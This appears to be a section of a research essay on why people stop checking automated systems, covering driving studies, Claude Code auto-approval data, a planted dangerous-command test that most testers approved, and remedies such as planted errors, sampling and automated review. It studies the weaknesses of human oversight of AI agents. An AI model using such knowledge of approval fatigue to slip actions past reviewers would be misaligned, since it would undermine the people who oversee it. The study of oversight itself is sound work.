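A month of driving gives people much more experience with a system than a laboratory session does. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 20 volunteers new cars for a month and recorded their behavior. Half of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead but requires the driver to pay attention.

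At first, these drivers behaved much the same with or without the system. After a month of using it, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off as when they drove manually.

The same people drove the same cars throughout, so the change cannot be due to better technology or to cautious drivers no longer using the system. Tiredness is also unlikely to be the cause, because the drivers could rest between trips. They must have learned something, but it may have been how long the car let them keep their hands off the wheel rather than how well it steered. The study did not measure their beliefs or how many hazards they missed, and only ten people drove the Volvo.

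Attention can also fall much faster than this. Over a simulated 40-minute drive in a partially automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards, and they did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They reported high workload and stress, so feeling safe probably wasn't why they got worse.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Users of AI coding agents also change how they supervise them as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before each action by default until August 2026, when automated review became the default on several plans. Users could turn these requests off, which gave the agent full auto-approval, and they could interrupt it while it worked.

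Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

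These figures suggest that experienced users supervise the agent differently, but perhaps no less closely. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can correct it only by interrupting. Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

But users don't always interrupt because they have found a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32 percent applied at every level of experience, these interruptions would have risen from about 1.6 to 2.9 percent of turns. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Without the total number of failures, we can't tell whether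 experienced users caught a larger or smaller share of them.

Growing trust would explain the rise in auto-approval, but so would the default setting, which required new users to approve actions until they found out how to change it. Some may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 percent of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes their habits. Auto-approvers will still make up 40 percent of experienced users if they are about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. That difference is plausible, since auto-approval makes the agent less tedious to use.

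The agent also improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell 39 percent, from 5.4 to 3.3. If success had risen from 28 to 56 percent, for example, failures would also have fallen by 39 percent, and staff could have intervened less simply because less went wrong. The comparison is rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the interventions cover all sessions.

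The growth in the longest turns is harder to explain by improved capability alone. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. If capability were the only cause, Anthropic would expect a jump with each new model release, but the rise was smooth. Users may have come to trust the agent more, but they may also have started giving it longer tasks.

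### The dangerous-command test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they still see. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check. If only one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

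The article also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, 13 times the rate at which they reject commands. Overall trust in the agent cannot explain this difference, because the agent is the same in both cases. Plans come up less often and give people more to have opinions about. A person may reject a plan without suspecting a mistake, because they want something different. Users may also believe, perhaps correctly, that the agent is better at routine commands than at planning.

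To measure the catch rate directly, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

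We would expect this decline if a run of harmless requests made people think the next one would be harmless too. By the rule of three, 50 harmless requests still leave open a danger rate of up to about 6 percent, so they were a poor reason to stop reading. But the same requests also gave testers practice at clicking "approve" and may have bored them. The test did not measure testers' beliefs, so it cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic also does not say whether it varied the timing of the command at random. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through them fastest.

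The early figure is at least as important. About 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command before a long record of harmless requests could reassure or tire them. Some may already have thought highly of the agent or been in the habit of approving everything. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully.

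Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code and published the test to support replacing most permission requests with automated review, which lets the agent work longer without stopping. A low human catch rate strengthens that case. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against malicious instructions.

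Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trust could explain this, but so could annoyance, since someone who thinks the agent makes mistakes may still decide that answering dozens of requests a day is not worth the trouble.

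### Fatigue and the cost of checking

Fatigue does not always make people check less. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. An automated aid diagnosed faults for them. At night they looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent by day. Of the 16 students who received the aid's first wrong diagnosis by day, 7 followed it, as did 1 of the 16 who received it at night.

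The students seem to have compensated for being tired, although their reactions in a side task got slower. They only had to keep this up for one night, and the experimenters had warned them to check. A person who approves commands all day may not make the same effort. Still, the result shows that fatigue and trust can have opposite effects on checking, and that tiredness is not necessarily the reason people check less late in the day.

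The tasks in the cockpit experiments competed for attention, so anyone who checked the meters had less left for the joystick and fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of such research that attention plays a central role in complacency. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and reported that simple practice does not overcome it.

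Checking an AI agent's work also takes more effort when the task is long. Among requests that reached Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. If oversight depended only on perceived reliability, people would supervise complex tasks more closely, assuming they expect more mistakes there. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps are added, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. Claude classified these actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

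In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when checking becomes easier. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and one said that without checking immediately, "it's hard for me to go back".

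The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully better at judging whether the agent's answer was right. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the checking model, easier checks should lead to a higher catch rate. For these participants, the benefit was mostly saved time, though a study of 12 people could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

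Eight of the 12 people in the first study also said they would want to do other things while the agent worked. That would put them in a similar position to the cockpit participants who missed failures because they had other tasks. Deadlines could have a similar effect, but none of these studies varied time pressure separately from workload.

### When trust and checking do not match

In the survey of 153 chatbot users, Pyae found no detectable relationship between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them. The correlation was 0.01, where −1 would mean that checking always fell as trust rose. If distrust were the main reason for checking, people who trusted the answers less should have checked them more. Of the participants, 37 percent agreed that they generally trusted the answers, while 67 percent said they double-checked information before acting on it.

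Pyae argues that people can check a system routinely even when they trust it. An accountant may add up a column twice without suspecting a mistake, and a chatbot user may look up a date out of the same habit. This would help oversight, because people with such a routine might keep checking as a model improved.

However, the survey is weak evidence that trust has no effect. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and random error in the answers makes any real correlation look weaker. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.15 to 0.17. If half the variation in each answer were random error, the true correlation could be as low as −0.30. People who check often and find few mistakes may also come to trust a chatbot more, which could hide a tendency for trusting people to check less.

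Programmers report the opposite combination, with widespread doubt and incomplete checking. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code review tools, 96 percent said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. This suggests that something other than trust stops many people from checking, although the 96 percent would include developers who trust the code almost completely, and the 48 percent would exclude those who check it nine times out of ten. Sonar also benefits if companies conclude that their programmers need help with checking.

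Surveys like these also record only whether people say they check. The programming experiment with silent defects showed that people can do extra checks and still miss most of the failures.

### Separating belief from other causes

The table shows whether each body of evidence includes a measure of what people believed and a count of the failures they missed.

| Evidence | Measured belief | Counted missed failures | Main alternative to perceived reliability |
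|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or varying automation | No | Yes | Competing tasks |
| Very reliable automation | Yes | Yes | Rarity of failures |
| Rare targets in images | No | Yes | Mind wandering and hasty responses |
| A month of partly automated driving | No | No | Learning what the car allows |
| Auto-approval in Claude Code | No | No | Default settings, who stays, better models |
| Dangerous commands | No | Yes | Habit, boredom and low stakes |
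| Survey of chatbot users | Yes | No | No link found |

Only the studies of very reliable automation have both measures, and in those studies the researchers changed the system's reliability as well as people's opinion of it. Several other results show that belief alone does not explain how much people check. Cockpit participants monitored well when they had no other task. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw uncertainty scores for each step opened fewer links, although their confidence in the answers did not change significantly.

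A variation on the dangerous-command test could show whether testers miss commands because they are tired or bored, because they believe the model is reliable, or out of habit. After 50 harmless requests, one group would take a break, which should restore their catch rate if they were tired or bored. A second group would continue without a break but learn that a less reliable model had taken over. If they started to catch more dangerous commands, the cause would be their beliefs about the model, since the requests and the work were the same. A third group would have to approve commands with a different key, to show how many misses came from habit.

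## Attempts to correct perception or make checking independent of it

If perceived reliability drives checking, correcting people's beliefs should change how much they check. If an intervention makes people check more without changing their beliefs, belief is not the only cause. Researchers have tried both approaches, but few measured both beliefs and checking.

### Displays and cues

The simplest correction is to show people how reliable a system is at the task in front of them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, had 70 people look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 88 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in a storm. In a preliminary test, people who examined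 the pictures themselves were right 83 percent of the time in good weather and 79 percent in a storm, so the drone was the better choice only in good weather.

An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Half of the groups also got a cue. People in these groups who repeatedly picked the worse option saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows how often people inspected by hand as the weather changed.

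| Group | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Participants who started in good weather and got no cue hardly reacted to the storm, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much worse. Their ability to tell potholes from clean road fell from 1.67 to 1.02, on a scale where 0 means guessing. For those who got the cue, it fell only from 1.46 to 1.29, a drop that could be due to chance. Half of this group's inspections during the storm were still automatic.

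The cue made less difference to people who started in the storm. Okamura and Yamada also tested for changes within each group and did not compare the groups directly, so the evidence for the cue rests mainly on the first storm in the table. The cue may not have corrected anyone's belief about the drone, because people could follow the message without thinking about why it appeared. The researchers also knew when the drone was worse than a person, which a developer may not know when a model fails silently on an unfamiliar task.

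In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) changed what an AI assistant showed each person based on how much that person trusted it. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from their symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

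When the AI disagreed with a doctor and was wrong, the doctor switched to its diagnosis 26 percent of the time if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These results are consistent with trust causing doctors to rely on the AI, but the researchers did not assign trust at random, so doctors who rarely trusted the AI may also have been more stubborn.

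The researchers assigned the remedies at random. One group saw a counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons the AI might be wrong, whenever their trust rose above 8. Switches to wrong answers then fell by 10 to 23 percent and final accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent, compared with equally trusting people who saw no counter-explanation. Another group saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust fell below 5, and they rejected fewer of its correct answers.

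Showing the same material all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. Timing therefore matters, but the assistant could choose the right moments only because people reported their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behavior, the estimates were too inaccurate to be useful.

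Teaching people where a model tends to fail would be a more lasting remedy. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that this made people better at predicting a language model's failures in 10 academic subjects and worse in 4. General lessons about AI have had mixed results too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

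### Training with real failures

A warning that a system can fail may have less effect than seeing it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analyzed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

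In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen the misses also looked at more of the system's readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute instead of 14.

By the second missed fault, the groups were almost equal, with 22 and 18 percent overlooking it. The untrained students had learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had from training, but training let students learn the lesson without missing a real fault.

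The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the session, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a system to doubt. A programmer who has encountered invented function names in training may be no better at noticing a missing requirement.

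These experiments support the claim that how much people check an aid depends on how reliable they think it is, because both groups had the same aid in the main session and only their experience of it differed. However, the researchers did not ask students how reliable they thought the aid was. The trained group had also practiced finding faults without an alarm, which could have helped them even if their opinion of the aid had not changed.

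Looking at the data also does not guarantee that people catch an error, since a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. This may be why Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following bad automated advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practice on deliberately wrong AI recommendations, but it does not report a trial of such training.

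### Test items in routine work

After training, a long run of successes can make people relax again. Many airports therefore keep testing their baggage screeners on the job. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether the image was a test. The tests let screeners see threats more often, give them feedback and measure their catch rate.

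Scores on the test images are a reasonably good measure of how well screeners detect real prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images had almost 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test.

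Measuring one person takes many tests, though. Buser and colleagues express the precision of a score as its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. If a score has reliability r, a score from k times as many tests has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, scores based on 93 tests had a reliability of 0.7, so twice as many tests would give 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Someone who reviews 20 AI outputs a day, 3 percent of them planted as tests, would need about 155 working days to see 93 tests.

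People can also learn to spot the tests. A screener who looks for oddities in the test images will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 percent to be unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse or seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 65 percent of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of those inside bags.

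At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognize the test images. By the last half-year, most screeners were close to the maximum, so it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7. Screeners also found a larger share of the test images than of the real items in covert tests. A screener who learns that a bag contained no test image may also assume that it contains no threat.

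None of this establishes that the tests make screeners better at finding real threats, but laboratory research gives some reason to expect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes studies by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for rare targets without feedback. A short block of searches with common targets and feedback made them more willing to report a target, and this lasted after targets became rare again.

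In one experiment, Schwark and colleagues told people searching images for targets that they had missed some, in images that actually contained none. They then found more of the real targets. This is unusually direct evidence that people find more targets when they think targets are more common, because the researchers changed that belief without changing how common the targets were. But people who are more willing to report a target usually also raise more false alarms.

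A second reader may still be a better use of effort than test items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which people working in pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone.

For AI, the idea is still mostly a proposal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests that organizations make a system give bad advice and see who follows it. Anthropic's similar dangerous-command test gave each tester one planted command to measure the catch rate, but did not examine whether regular tests would raise that rate. There do not seem to be any trials of regular tests in real AI work yet.

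In such trials, a planted error in a contract or a program could end up in the finished work unless someone reliably removed it. Airports largely avoid this problem because the X-ray system can remove a fictional gun from the screen at once. If another model writes the planted errors, they may also differ from the mistakes that the first model makes by itself. Users could then become good at finding planted errors while still missing the natural ones.

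### Checks that do not depend on belief

An organization can also decide in advance what people must check. If reviewers examine a random share s of a model's outputs and detect a failure in an examined output with probability d, they catch a share s × d of all failures on average. This catch rate doesn't depend on how reliable anyone thinks the model is, as long as the reviewers stay equally thorough.

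If reviewers examine a random 20 percent of outputs and find 90 percent of the failures in them, they catch only 18 percent of all failures. Random sampling is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, but a good way to keep beliefs about a model's reliability accurate. With 200 outputs a month and a failure rate of 5 percent, the reviewers have a 16 percent chance of finding no failures in one month and less than a 1 percent chance of finding none in three. Finding failures this regularly would interrupt the loop in which less checking makes a model seem more reliable.

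Choosing which tasks to check by their stakes prevents more harm for the same effort than choosing them at random. Suppose a tenth of the tasks carry 80 percent of the possible loss, all tasks are equally likely to fail, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the failures in the tasks they check. Checking every task in that tenth would prevent 72 percent of the expected loss, while checking the same number of tasks at random would prevent 9 percent.

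People already vary how much they check AI output. Participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that they accepted it more readily when little was at stake, but also when they were short of time or uninterested in the task. A rule based on stakes would keep the first adjustment and remove the other two. Some organizations also limit how long an agent can run alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

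The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. The same paper compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's, probably because the second system was better at indicating which of its answers needed review. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss that the second system needed about a quarter less review.

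Rules that require a check cannot easily ensure that people do it well. The literature-review tool that Islam and colleagues studied requires researchers to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but it cannot detect whether they read what they approve. One of the people Dissanayake and her co-authors interviewed said that, when very busy, they might act "mindlessly" without noticing.

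What reviewers are shown can affect how many errors they find. In a study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarizing a web agent's finished work. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of what the agent had done. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The study is small, but it suggests that a required check should make people compare the result with the request instead of reviewing the agent's steps.

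Other prompts try to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such interventions reduced overreliance on AI, though people liked them less than easier interfaces. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple version with science questions. When people's trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. They followed fewer wrong answers and made better final choices.

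The pause gave people no new information about the AI, so it probably worked without correcting their beliefs. Delay alone was not enough, because a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not help. Everyone in the experiment had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but this evidently did not prevent overreliance. At work, a ten-second pause before each of 100 daily approvals would take about 17 minutes a day, and people could look at something else during the pauses.

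People may prefer easier checks to slower approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. A company that cannot change what its staff think of a model can therefore still reduce the effort of correcting it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers also rotate overseers to protect their attention, which addresses fatigue rather than trust.

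Finally, a company can replace routine human approval with automated review, in which software examines each action and passes only doubtful ones to a person. If the software catches a share a of failures and the person catches a share h of what remains, the combined catch rate is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose a person working alone catches half of all failures. If software that catches 80 percent is added and the person relaxes, catching only 20 percent of what the software misses, the combined rate is 84 percent. Even if the person stops checking, it is 80 percent. Adding software lowers the combined rate only if the software catches fewer failures than the person used to and the person relaxes by more than the software makes up for. If the software catches only 20 percent, the combined rate falls below the original 50 percent once the person catches less than 37.5 percent of what the software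 misses.

Automated review does not remove the problem of perceived reliability, because someone still has to decide how far to trust the software. It gives no alert when it misses a failure, and the failures it misses may be the same ones that people find hardest to see. A company that uses it therefore still needs to have people check a sample of cases to learn how much the software misses.

### Howarth's advice

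The psychologist C. I. Howarth proposed instead that safety programs in general should improve objective safety as much as possible while changing perceived risk as little as possible. His advice fits Klebelsberg's model of felt and real safety, and the hidden beams inside car doors are close to what he recommended.

In the checking model used earlier, users who learn that an AI model has become more reliable have a lower total cost but miss more failures than users who don't. Suppose the failure rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. A user who knows this catches 17 percent of failures, so 0.83 percent of uses go wrong unnoticed, the same as before the improvement. A user who still believes the rate is 5 percent catches 83 percent, so only 0.17 percent of uses go wrong unnoticed. But this user puts so much effort into checking that their total cost is 0.0225 per use, compared with 0.0092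 for the informed user.

Not telling users about the improvement therefore protects other people but leaves the user worse off. In this example, people are better off overall only if an uncaught failure does more than three times as much damage in total as it does to the user. When the losses fall only on users, withholding the information just makes them waste effort.

Part of the objection to hiding improvements in reliability is that it is dishonest. People need to know how reliable a system is to decide how to spend their time, and a developer who hides an improvement makes that decision for them. A car maker that doesn't mention a door beam takes little away from drivers, who could hardly use the information, but AI users could use information about reliability every day. People would also be less likely to believe warnings from a developer known to understate its models' reliability.

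Underestimating a system's reliability can also lead people to underuse it. Suppose someone makes mistakes in 3 percent of tasks and believes a model fails in 5 percent, when it actually fails in 1 percent. They may do the work by hand and make three times as many mistakes as the model would have made unchecked. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quizzes, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6 percent of attempts, more often than they followed an incorrect one. The doctors who rejected most of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low made the same kind of mistake.

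The advice would also be hard to follow for long. Companies sell AI models on their reliability, so a developer that kept quiet about an improvement would lose customers to competitors that advertised theirs. Independent testers would publish the results anyway. Even if the developer said nothing, perceived reliability would rise because users of a better model see fewer failures. Swedish drivers lost their extra caution within about a year of the switch to driving on the right, without being told to.

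A narrower version of the advice avoids most of these problems. Developers can publish accurate figures but leave out uninformative reassurance, such as a product name that suggests the system needs no supervision. They can also add protections that work without the user's attention, such as backups that let people undo an agent's mistakes. If Elvik was right that people respond less to measures that limit injuries than to those that prevent accidents, users should relax their checks less in response to backups than to a lower failure rate, even when they know about the backups.

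Where other people bear the losses, an employer can openly require more checking. For example, it can plant errors and tell workers that some items are tests without saying which, as is done with airport screeners. Suppose an AI model fails in 1 percent of uses and planted errors raise the total to 4 percent. If missing a planted error is as bad for users as missing a real one, and they can't tell the two apart, then in the checking model they will catch 67 percent of failures instead of 17 percent. They will also put 16 times as much effort into checking, so whoever benefits from the extra care should expect to pay for that work.
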